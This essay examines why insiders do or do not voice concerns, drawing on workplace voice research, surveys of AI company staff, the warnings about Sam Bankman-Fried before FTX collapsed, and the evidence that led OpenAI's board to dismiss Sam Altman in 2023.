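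Both beliefs have some basis. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) found that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing practice than to those who supported it, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed research on what happens after people speak up, including studies in which managers or co-workers disparaged or ostracized them. If a manager feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, even colleagues who were not part of the conversation may think less of the person who made it and reconsider making suggestions of their own.

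Warnings are probably riskier to voice than suggestions. Researchers call a suggestion "promotive voice" and a warning about something harmful "prohibitive voice". Nieberle and Fladerer note that listeners may miss the good intention behind a warning because it makes them defensive. According to *Employee Voice and Silence*, people feel more anxious after raising a problem and prouder after making a suggestion. Someone who has done both will therefore have learned to prefer suggestions.

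Whether a warning is heeded also depends on who gives it. Supervisors give more credit to high-status employees, even when low-status employees speak up more often. This is a problem for safety, since the person who reads the logs may be junior. A friendly relationship with the boss helps only up to a point, and employees who are very close to their managers speak up less than those who are moderately close, perhaps because they have more to lose. Employees with better access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony. A new channel can therefore bring in more messages but still miss the most important ones.

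The evidence on what happens after employees speak up is less precise than it looks. Nieberle and Fladerer found that studies often leave unclear who rated an employee's voice and who had heard it, and that "endorsement" covers quite different reactions by managers. A manager who nods and one who stops a launch may both count as having endorsed a concern. The difference matters for understanding disasters, because a manager can believe a warning without acting on it.

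A more basic limitation is that most of this research concerns everyday problems. An employee who suspects that a release could kill people has far more reason to speak than one who dislikes the expense system, but the accusation would also be much more serious, and the employee has probably never seen a colleague make one. Silence about rare and catastrophic risks may therefore be either more common or less common than silence about everyday problems in ordinary companies.

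### What AI company staff say

Gladstone AI, a small American company, conducted the first large set of interviews that included frontier AI staff. The US State Department had commissioned it to study the security risks of advanced AI. For its report *Defense in Depth* (2024), Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and employees of frontier companies. Many technical staff said privately that their own companies' security could not withstand a sustained attempt to steal their models. The interviews showed that some employees would share such concerns with an outsider who promised discretion, but they were not designed to find out how many people had first told a manager, or why others had not.

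The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project in Berlin that supports concerned insiders, asked more directly about barriers to speaking up in a 2025 survey. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the survey while it was still running, in an interview for *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI circulated a separate link for each company through its network, then added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. Before the survey, Koch and his colleagues had spoken to 170 governance researchers and a smaller, unspecified number of insiders.

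AIWI has used the survey in a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Neither the campaign's page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, nor the post announcing it, *Call on AI Companies*, gives the number of respondents, which makes the percentages hard to use. For example, Koch said that 55% of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. If only 20 people answered, the true share could easily lie anywhere between about 34% and 74%, even if AIWI had picked them at random. With 200 respondents, the range would shrink to roughly 48% to 62%.

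AIWI did not pick its respondents at random, and a larger sample would not correct for that. People in a whistleblower charity's network probably worry more about their employers than their colleagues do. According to *Call on AI Companies*, every insider AIWI had spoken to supported its campaign. Either the campaign's demand is uncontroversial among staff, or AIWI mostly hears from people who already agree with it. But the most frightened employees may also avoid any survey about whistleblowing, which would make the results too reassuring.

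With those reservations, the answers point to several obstacles. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. One worried about turning minor issues into major crises. This obstacle resembles the rule about solid data, but it takes effect earlier, because someone who cannot tell whether a test result is alarming is not yet deciding whom to tell. Protection from retaliation would not help such a person much, but a confidential conversation with an independent expert might. AIWI runs a service that arranges these conversations, so it has an interest in this finding, though that does not make the finding wrong.

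Respondents most clearly saw reporting as futile when it came to governments. None was confident that officials would understand a report and act on it. Almost none could name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and a few thought their only option was to go straight to a journalist. Someone who believes this may find that step too drastic and stay silent, even about a concern that a regulator would have wanted to hear.

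Some did not know how to raise a concern inside the company either. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the vast majority of respondents had received no training in how to do so, and staff at one company Koch did not name were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board. Finding out can feel risky too. One respondent was uncomfortable asking about the company's procedures directly, and a former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had attended a whistleblowing course. If that is true, an employee who takes the course to learn the rules signals to her managers that she may be about to use them.

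Another respondent expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is close to what people said in 2003, when more of them feared for their reputations and relationships than for their jobs. AIWI prints such remarks on its page as quotations, but Koch said on the podcast that they were rephrased. Rephrasing may protect the respondents' identities, but the wording, including the contrast between subtle and overt retaliation, may be partly AIWI's.

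*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a more recent survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted by the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

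The 82% figure is weak evidence of silence about dangerous AI. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. "AI workers" is also a far larger group than the staff of frontier companies. The question also specified professional risk as the motive, so someone who kept quiet only because nobody would listen should have answered no. The survey therefore cannot be used to compare fear with futility as reasons for silence. The answers about equity are still interesting because few people at ordinary companies have so much of their wealth tied to their employer's reputation.

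Equity could also silence people who are not afraid of anyone. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which considers how outsiders might check whether companies keep their safety promises, suggests that staff may censor themselves when a model's release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone. An employee who delays a release then costs herself and her colleagues money. Staff may also worry that talking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement. This is an argument about incentives, not a finding from interviews, but it applies to surveys too, because the people with the most to report may be the least sure they are allowed to answer.

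They may also doubt that a survey is anonymous. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* cites a February 2026 press report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to journalists. An employee who has read this might reasonably refuse to fill in a questionnaire on a work laptop.

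A November 2026 news article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is good evidence that the worry exists inside the companies, but it cannot establish how common the worry is, because reporters look for people with something to tell. AIWI's collection of cases has the same limit. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of them about named people. All six had tried internal channels first, but somebody who tried an internal channel and then gave up would not have become a case.

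AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. They cover what concerns people could raise, how they evaluate those concerns, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. Participants can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, so that participants have no reason to make an employer look better or worse than it is.

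The hard part is checking that anonymous respondents work where they claim to. AIWI plans to do this by controlling how it distributes the links, asking trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could answer, and looking for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form. Tracking those movements is in tension with the promise, on the same page, to collect no metadata, and a cautious insider might notice. The design also leaves the earlier problem of self-selection unsolved, because verifying that a respondent works at OpenAI does not show how she differs from the colleagues who ignored the link. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, so even a hundred genuine responses would cover a useful share of that group. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to have come out by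 early December 2026.

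## What insiders knew about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say, but some of the evidence about FTX dates from before its collapse. Colleagues who distrusted Sam Bankman-Fried wrote down their complaints in 2018, four years before the exchange went bankrupt. Emails, chat logs and a forecasting record from the intervening years show some of what other people thought of him.

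### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organizations. They planned to trade cryptocurrencies and give half the profits to charity. The main backers and most of the early staff were effective altruists, and colleagues trusted one another enough to leave many arrangements informal. Some executives believed they had agreed that Bankman-Fried would own 40% of the firm, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as the sole owner (*Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*).

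Within months, several colleagues realized they did not know how much money Alameda had. According to *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns* (Fox Business, carrying Wall Street Journal reporting), the firm kept poor records and mixed its trading capital with its operating cash. A series of late transfers of the cryptocurrency XRP cost it several million dollars. Colleagues proposed stricter controls, but Bankman-Fried thought these would slow trading and reduce profits. Outsiders found it hard to learn about these problems. Alexander Pack, an investor, told Fortune (2022) that trading errors had cost Alameda about $15 million, and that its executives spoke openly about the losses only after some months of questions.

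In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, California. They offered to buy him out for $1 million, according to his notes, if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to leave if he refused. He listened in silence and walked out. The next day he told them he was staying. The rest of the management team and about half of the 30 employees resigned. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on the job.

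In a document prepared for the meeting and seen by TIME's reporters, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers" and of not telling investors about poor results. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

This is an unusually good record of a concern because the executives knew the business from the inside and wrote before anyone could know the outcome. But if they were right, it shows only that Bankman-Fried had misled Alameda's wealthy backers. FTX, whose customers later lost their money, did not exist yet, and prosecutors date the FTX fraud from 2019.

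Bankman-Fried told the Wall Street Journal that the group had left because of personal disputes and their lack of productivity. But in his 2018 notes, he had conceded part of their case: "No one was ultimately making sure that our trading and accounting were OK." He also wrote that Alameda had dealt with these problems in March, before the confrontation.

### The warnings to effective altruism leaders

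Around the time of the split and in the following months, Mac Aulay and others warned three leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried, according to four people who knew about the conversations. One was William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of CEA, who had first persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away. The others were Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky, joint head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TIME's sources said Mac Aulay had raised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his control of the whole company and his relationships with subordinates.

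At least three people raised concerns about Bankman-Fried with MacAskill. In an email that TIME saw, a senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Two people said that leaders had treated the matter as "he said-she said", and others remembered them calling it a typical start-up squabble. The people who knew about the problem had told people who could act, but those people did not fully believe them.

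Warnings about Bankman-Fried were discounted partly because of who gave them. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who left Alameda with Mac Aulay, recalled her own warnings in a November 2022 comment on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues. She remembers telling a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell. She expects they thought she was exaggerating, since she was traumatized and probably seemed unreliable. The people who have suffered most under a dishonest boss often know the most about him, but their anger can make them less convincing.

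Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was not on the call, but she was waiting with Mac Aulay at an airport and spoke to her straight after it. MacAskill later contacted Mac Aulay about the allegation. He said on a podcast that the conversation had been heated, that Mac Aulay did not think he had meant to intimidate her, and that he remembered it being about a different issue.

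One early employee who had seen how Bankman-Fried behaved told TIME that his standing among effective altruists and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for the movement's organizations. Someone who did warn others said that Bankman-Fried had used this standing as a threat: "Will and Holden would believe me over you." His response to critics seems to have varied. He knew that another former employee was telling job candidates not to join Alameda, and that person is not aware of any retaliation.

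Leaving an ordinary company usually frees a person to criticize it, but people who left Alameda still depended on the same small movement for their next job, their funding and many of their friendships. Resigning therefore did not make it much less risky to speak out.

The group that left also told some of Alameda's investors about their concerns, but never went to a regulator. At the time, Alameda traded only for a few rich backers, so small investors had no money at risk.

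Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*. Leaders had been debating his place there since 2018. MacAskill says he asked an investor closely involved in the Alameda dispute whether to remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested a change, partly because the centre by then employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him. Bankman-Fried agreed to step down during a wider reform of the board, with no public explanation that would have warned outsiders.

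### How FTX's success changed people's minds

MacAskill (2024) writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* that people who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict. MacAskill's summary does not mention dishonesty, which TIME's sources say Mac Aulay had raised with him. He calls the split a management dispute, and says that the people who left expected Alameda to fail and that he believed them.

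Then Bankman-Fried founded FTX, and both companies appeared enormously successful. Leading venture capital firms invested. MacAskill concluded that the critics had been mistaken, or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

By 2022, people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried were advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants and trading on FTX, and some kept a large share of their wealth there. After the collapse, one of his most hostile critics told MacAskill that even they had started trading on the exchange. Another former employee had expected Alameda to collapse and thought FTX was a bad idea. This person wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" when neither company seemed to fail.

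The critics conceded too much when Bankman-Fried became wealthy. His success made their forecast that Alameda would fail look wrong, but it was no evidence against the misleading figures and missing controls they had reported seeing. A dishonest trader can do very well for several years, especially while prices are rising. The critics could have dropped the forecast and still worried about what they had seen.

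The critics' return to FTX was also weaker evidence than it looked. As one reader pointed out to MacAskill, people who stayed close to FTX had access to its money, while those who kept away suffered personally and professionally. An outsider who saw a former critic accept a grant could not tell whether the critic now trusted Bankman-Fried or just needed the grant. The investors were not a strong check either. MacAskill now thinks nobody should rely on venture capitalists to detect fraud, because it is often not in their interest to look for it. The result resembled an informational cascade, since few of these people had checked anything themselves.

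In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In under nine months that year, the FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including over $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill. A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. MacAskill does not list money among his reasons, and it is hard to know how much it mattered, since Bankman-Fried's wealth made him useful and also seemed to prove his critics wrong.

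### One listener's account

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Alameda started in the offices downstairs, and several of his friends worked there. Soon after FTX collapsed, he wrote down what he had heard about Bankman-Fried and when, and later published the account with some details blurred.

In early 2018, friends told Soares about the mass resignation. He offered sympathy but didn't ask for details, because he usually ignored quarrels among acquaintances and thought Alameda was finished. He also believed that a friend had signed a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticize an organization, often in return for money or equity), and it seemed antisocial to pry.

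The agreement probably didn't exist. In the discussion under the Future Fund's resignation statement, two people who left Alameda in 2018 said that their severance terms contained no such promise. One of them had helped negotiate the terms and was fairly confident that nobody else's contained it either. Bouscal had helped spread the belief that the agreement existed. She had refused to sign her own, partly because she thought it would stop her from criticizing the company. After checking her records, she concluded that the negotiators had probably taken the clause out. Soares hadn't questioned his friend because he believed there was an agreement. He now thinks he should have asked anyway and let his friend decide what to tell him in confidence.

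In late 2020, a friend told Soares stories that made Bankman-Fried sound ruthless and willing to break informal promises. Soares urged the friend to speak publicly and offered his support. The friend declined because speaking up seemed futile after telling various people in the community to no effect. A survey covering only 2020 would have missed those earlier attempts.

During the same conversation, the friend asked whether it would be good or bad for the world if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares guessed that it would be good. The friend later told him that this answer had undermined his offer of support, but Soares had completely forgotten giving it.

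Soares's friend was worried about how Bankman-Fried behaved, but Soares responded by considering whether he meant well. He thought Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to do good, saw this as conflicting with the stories about bad conduct, and ended up unsure. But a person can sincerely intend to give away a fortune and still cheat people to get it, and a noble purpose may make the cheating easier to excuse. Soares believes that if he had looked for an explanation that fitted all of his evidence, he would have seen that his friend was describing someone dangerous. Instead, when Bankman-Fried began to give large sums to causes such as pandemic prevention, the gifts seemed to be evidence against the stories.

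Soares was never sure enough to do much. In an early 2021 chat, he told a friend that he was "a little wary" of Bankman-Fried and suggested talking to one person with good experiences of him and one with bad. He also knew of rumours that Bankman-Fried skirted regulations, but he considered many regulations harmful and did not take skirting them as a sign of theft.

Between November 5 and 7, 2022, when FTX was already in trouble, a cryptocurrency trader asked Soares directly whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money. Soares said he would be very surprised if the money was not there. He is glad the trader asked, because otherwise hindsight might have led him to remember being more suspicious than he was.

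Other listeners may have believed the warnings but decided they didn't matter. The friend told Soares that some people replied, in effect, that if sociopaths were going to hold power anyway, they might as well be effective altruists. More evidence of bad character would not have changed these people's minds.

Important details also got lost as the story passed between people. Somebody who asked leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried in 2021 heard that early Alameda had been "a hard breakup" and that the people who left felt cheated. Nobody mentioned the poor financial controls or a broken agreement, so this person tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his promises.

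A grantee at Lightcone, which FTX's foundation funded, had meanwhile been warning colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for lying. Almost everyone who had shared concerns with the grantee seemed afraid of retaliation and gave details only in confidence. The grantee later regretted agreeing to so much confidentiality, and thought that taking FTX's money had made it harder to criticize the company. The promises of secrecy protected frightened sources but also prevented people from comparing what they knew.

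In late 2021, someone who followed FTX closely online heard a former Alameda employee refer to FTX as Alameda's new name. The remark was alarming because the two companies had always presented themselves as separate. The person mentioned it a few times to their partner but told nobody else, because they thought someone of their low status would achieve nothing by speaking up.

### Inside FTX

FTX held its customers' deposits, and Alameda was supposed to be a separate company that traded on the exchange. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had ordered a feature in FTX's software that let Alameda take money from the exchange. A few employees found traces of the feature about six months before the collapse.

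Jim Outen and his supervisor, chief risk officer Julie Schoening, worked for LedgerX, an American company that FTX had bought. On May 5, 2022, Outen wrote to Schoening that there were places in the code where "Alameda gets special treatment in one way or another". PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda 'Backdoor' Long Before Collapse* quotes the message from Wall Street Journal reporting. Schoening replied that FTX's rules were less strict because it was based in the Bahamas, but agreed that "we should clean up this sort of stuff".

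According to DL News, Schoening reported the problem to LedgerX's chief executive, Zach Dexter, who raised it with Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive. Singh removed a section of the code, and Dexter believed this had settled the matter. Singh later pleaded guilty to his part in the fraud.

Everyone in this chain passed the concern on, and it led to a visible change. But Singh, who decided whether the problem was solved, was one of the people responsible for it. Dexter needed someone independent to find out what Alameda had done with its privileges, for example by comparing what FTX owed its customers with what it held. An anonymous channel would have worked no better if its reports had gone to Singh.

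Schoening lost her job in August 2022, but accounts differ on why, so it is unclear whether FTX punished her for speaking up. LedgerX's new owner denies that any of its employees knew about code that let Alameda take customers' assets. The denial is compatible with the messages, since an employee could notice that the software gave Alameda special treatment without learning that this enabled theft.

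The head of FTX's American exchange says he also complained formally in writing, in April 2022, about the company's organizational problems and said he would resign if nobody addressed them. He says someone then threatened, on Bankman-Fried's behalf, to fire him and destroy his reputation, and that he was told to withdraw the complaint and deliver an apology written for him. After he left, investors kept asking whether Bankman-Fried approved of his new company, which suggests why such a threat could be effective.

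Friendship delayed suspicion too. Adam Yedidia, an FTX employee who had known Bankman-Fried since university, testified that he stood by his friend until he learned that Alameda had used customers' deposits to pay its creditors. WHDH's *SBF's actions were 'flagrantly wrong,' former FTX employee testifies* reports that he called this "flagrantly wrong". A report that Bankman-Fried was unpleasant to work for would hardly have had the same effect on him.

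FTX's accounts contained warning signs, but few people saw enough of the accounts to notice them. Robert Cleary, a former prosecutor who examined FTX's affairs for the bankruptcy court, described an attempt to show that the American exchange could cover its customers' balances. Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don't have to* gives the figures as $138.5 million in the bank against $184.7 million in customers' balances. Caroline Papadopoulos, the exchange's controller, objected that the calculation also counted cash that did not belong to the exchange, and called it "nonsense". Her concern was easy to justify, but the figures dated from around the time of the bankruptcy, when a warning could no longer prevent much. Cleary found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell, an outside law firm that had worked for FTX, knew about the fraud.

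Very few insiders knew about the fraud. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Singh and two other executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only the three of them and Bankman-Fried had known. They were taking part in it, so they had an obvious reason not to report it. Everyone else had at most seen a sign that something was wrong, such as the strange code.

### The Effective Ventures investigation

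Effective Ventures, the parent organization of CEA, commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) announced that they had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details, saying that doing so could reveal what people had said in confidence and give up legal protections. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

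Halperin (2023), one of the Mintz investigators, confirmed the announcement and noted that it was consistent with the testimony about the four people who knew. There is little reason to doubt the finding, but it is narrow. None of the people who warned the movement's leaders in 2018 and 2019 said that they had reported a specific crime, so Mintz's published conclusion would still be true even if a leader had heard every warning and ignored them all.

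Critics wanted answers about the warnings. *We need an independent investigation* criticizes discrepancies between what leaders had said, or failed to say, and what the press had reported. The post also says Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures because she thought it had not reformed enough.

One of the disputed events took place in July 2022, four months before the collapse, when somebody in a private Slack group for senior effective altruists passed on a remark from a government official who had apparently been investigating Bankman-Fried. The New Yorker later published parts of the exchange. The person who posted the remark warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was already very bad in some circles and might get "much, much worse", but treated this as a problem for the movement's public image and assumed that people working on public relations already knew. This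 looks like the volunteer's dilemma with an extra difficulty, because the people expected to deal with the problem were responsible for publicity and had no duty to find out whether customers' money was safe.

The investigation also delayed other accounts. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but he says Mintz strongly opposed publishing it because it might influence witnesses, and that the firm might have resigned if he had published it. He spoke in the spring of 2024. The investigators had a sound reason, but for a year people who wanted to learn from the case had to rely mainly on press reports and anonymous comments.

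Britain's Charity Commission also looked into Effective Ventures and concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest after FTX failed. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* later acknowledged that the organization's mistakes had harmed the community, and repeated that Mintz had found no knowledge of the fraud.

### What better use of the warnings could have achieved

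People who knew about the early warnings disagree about whether they should have prompted more action. Some think the evidence showed only that the founder was unpleasant. The former employee who conceded defeat had thought of Bankman-Fried as someone who "plays hardball", but not obviously more than other successful business people. Bitter splits between founders are common, and few end in an $8 billion fraud. A commenter on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* argued that rumour mills are, almost by definition, poor at detecting fraud, because clear evidence would not remain a rumour.

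Even the complaints about accounting could be read in more than one way. Under MacAskill's post, one commenter saw the mixing of Alameda's funds as a sign of fraud. Another replied that a firm trading its own capital has no particular need to keep its trading money separate from the rest, so the mixing was a sign of incompetence at most. The claim that Bankman-Fried misreported figures to investors is harder to explain away. It concerns honesty about money, and a listener who treated it like a complaint about his rudeness to colleagues missed the most useful part of the warning.

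In November 2022, a person who had known about Bankman-Fried's character early on asked what people would have expected them to do. They had told others not to trust him, but they had no convincing evidence to give the authorities. Publishing their suspicions would have bordered on slander and made a permanent enemy of a very powerful man. This person was right to warn others privately, and it was reasonable for them not to go public.

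Others think people could have limited the damage by pooling what they knew. The best evidence for this comes from a commenter under MacAskill's post who had kept a log of predictions. In November 2021, this person estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose money. Besides the old quarrel at Alameda, the commenter knew of warnings that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly and buying large amounts of its own tokens to prop up their price. They told somebody this, but that person did not react strongly and later forgot most of it. Other people were too busy to discuss it or worried about sharing sensitive information.

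The log is valuable because hindsight cannot have altered it, but it does not show that anyone had identified the fraud. The forecaster was thinking of hackers and bad investments. In March 2022, they lowered the estimate to 5%. They later explained that they were reassured because FTX had survived a market crash, received an investment from the venture capital firm Sequoia, and been audited. They eventually lost some of their own savings. A public forecasting site put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at only 1.3%.

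Still, a 10% risk was a good reason to keep savings elsewhere and to decline to vouch for Bankman-Fried, though it was far too low to justify calling him a thief. The forecaster had also recommended leaving "FTX" out of the name of the Future Fund. Steps like these would have done little harm if Bankman-Fried had turned out to be honest. Soares thinks a public account of the early problems might have led the movement to keep more distance from him, which could have weakened his reputation and somewhat reduced the number of his victims.

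Pooling the warnings would probably not have stopped the theft. Many came from one group of people who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried together, so they were not independent. Only four people knew the decisive fact. MacAskill thinks that better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried "might have helped a bit", but that knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more. The company had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer.

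These two views are more compatible than they may seem. The executives who confronted Bankman-Fried in 2018 had complained about this kind of problem. Nobody could have determined from their document whether FTX was sound in 2021, but it would have given readers reason to ask who kept the accounts and who could overrule the founder. Major investors and the charities that took FTX's money could have asked the company these questions without accusing anyone, revealing a source, or deciding whether Mac Aulay or Bankman-Fried was telling the truth about the split.

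Nobody in the movement clearly had the job of asking about concerns. One person took theirs to CEA's community health team, assuming it was responsible, and found that it lacked the resources to deal with them. Another commenter replied that the team mostly handled problems between individuals, and said they would not have expected it to judge whether a business was run responsibly.

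## How concerns about OpenAI's chief executive reached its board in 2023

Unlike the effective altruism movement, OpenAI had people whose job was to follow up concerns about its leadership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered to the board of a non-profit that controlled the business and had a duty to keep it to its founding mission of building AI safely for the benefit of humanity. In 2023, senior staff told directors that Altman's statements were unreliable. The directors believed them and dismissed him on November 17. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

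People still dispute whether the warnings were accurate. Missing money and a criminal conviction eventually supported Bankman-Fried's critics, but no court has found that Altman misled OpenAI's board, and he denies trying to.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had paid for. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but at least about two years after the events, and some had money or reputations at stake.

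### From a private complaint to a 52-page memo

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, first took her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated September 30, 2022, in which Murati wrote that constant panic was causing chaos and that priorities kept changing. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so she would not hear them from others. She later testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

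Some of the concerns were also about honesty. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She also complained more broadly that he kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

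Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was also a director. He had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year but had not proposed it because "it didn't seem feasible", he testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Of the six who remained, three had no job at the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

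Sutskever stayed silent that year because he thought speaking up would be futile, and he had an unusually concrete reason to think so, since he could count the board's votes. Once the votes had changed, he approached Toner, whose testimony Fortune (2026) reports. He then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. In a second memo, he criticized Greg Brockman, OpenAI's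 president and board chair.

In the deposition, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives the impression that he gathered evidence for longer than he described. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also approached the board herself in the weeks before the dismissal, as the New York Times reported the following March (Isaac, 2024).

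### Small incidents seen by different people

The directors already had their own doubts. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced their existing concerns. The directors had no single cause for the dismissal and spoke of "a pattern of behavior."

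*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from the directors' depositions. Together with Sutskever's deposition, these extracts show how scattered the evidence was. The last column below gives readings that a sympathetic listener could have suggested, not explanations that Altman has offered.

| What the witnesses alleged | Who noticed | A possible innocent reading |
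|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | The directors, afterwards | He did not expect this release to matter much |
| He did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | D'Angelo, after other investors and founders questioned him at a dinner | He thought of the ownership as a formality |
| He wrongly said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Murati | He misunderstood a lawyer |
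| He wrongly said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley | He read too much into a vague remark |
| He tried to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that did not meet the board's agreed definition | Toner | He honestly thought the conflict had become serious |
| He gave Sutskever and another researcher conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever | He had not decided, or wanted to avoid a quarrel |

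McCauley confirmed three further factors. Altman had told the board that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a claim the directors came to regard as a misrepresentation. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. The directors also thought he was stalling on adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner said he mostly proposed candidates with commercial start-up backgrounds.

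A dishonest chief executive would produce incidents like these, but so would a disorganized one whose company was growing very fast, and Murati complained mainly of disorganization in her 2022 document. How much the incidents prove depends on how much more likely they are under dishonesty than under disorganization, so two careful people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether Altman was a liar. Suppose a director starts with a 10% suspicion of dishonesty and learns of six independent incidents. If each is twice as likely under dishonesty as under disorganization, the probability of dishonesty rises to 88%. If each is only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to 25%.

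The memo's claims also came from fewer independent sources than its length suggested. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through it with Sutskever and asked where each claim came from. The memo said that Altman had lost his earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had not checked with Lightcap. Murati was also the source for a claim that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, whose opinion about GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

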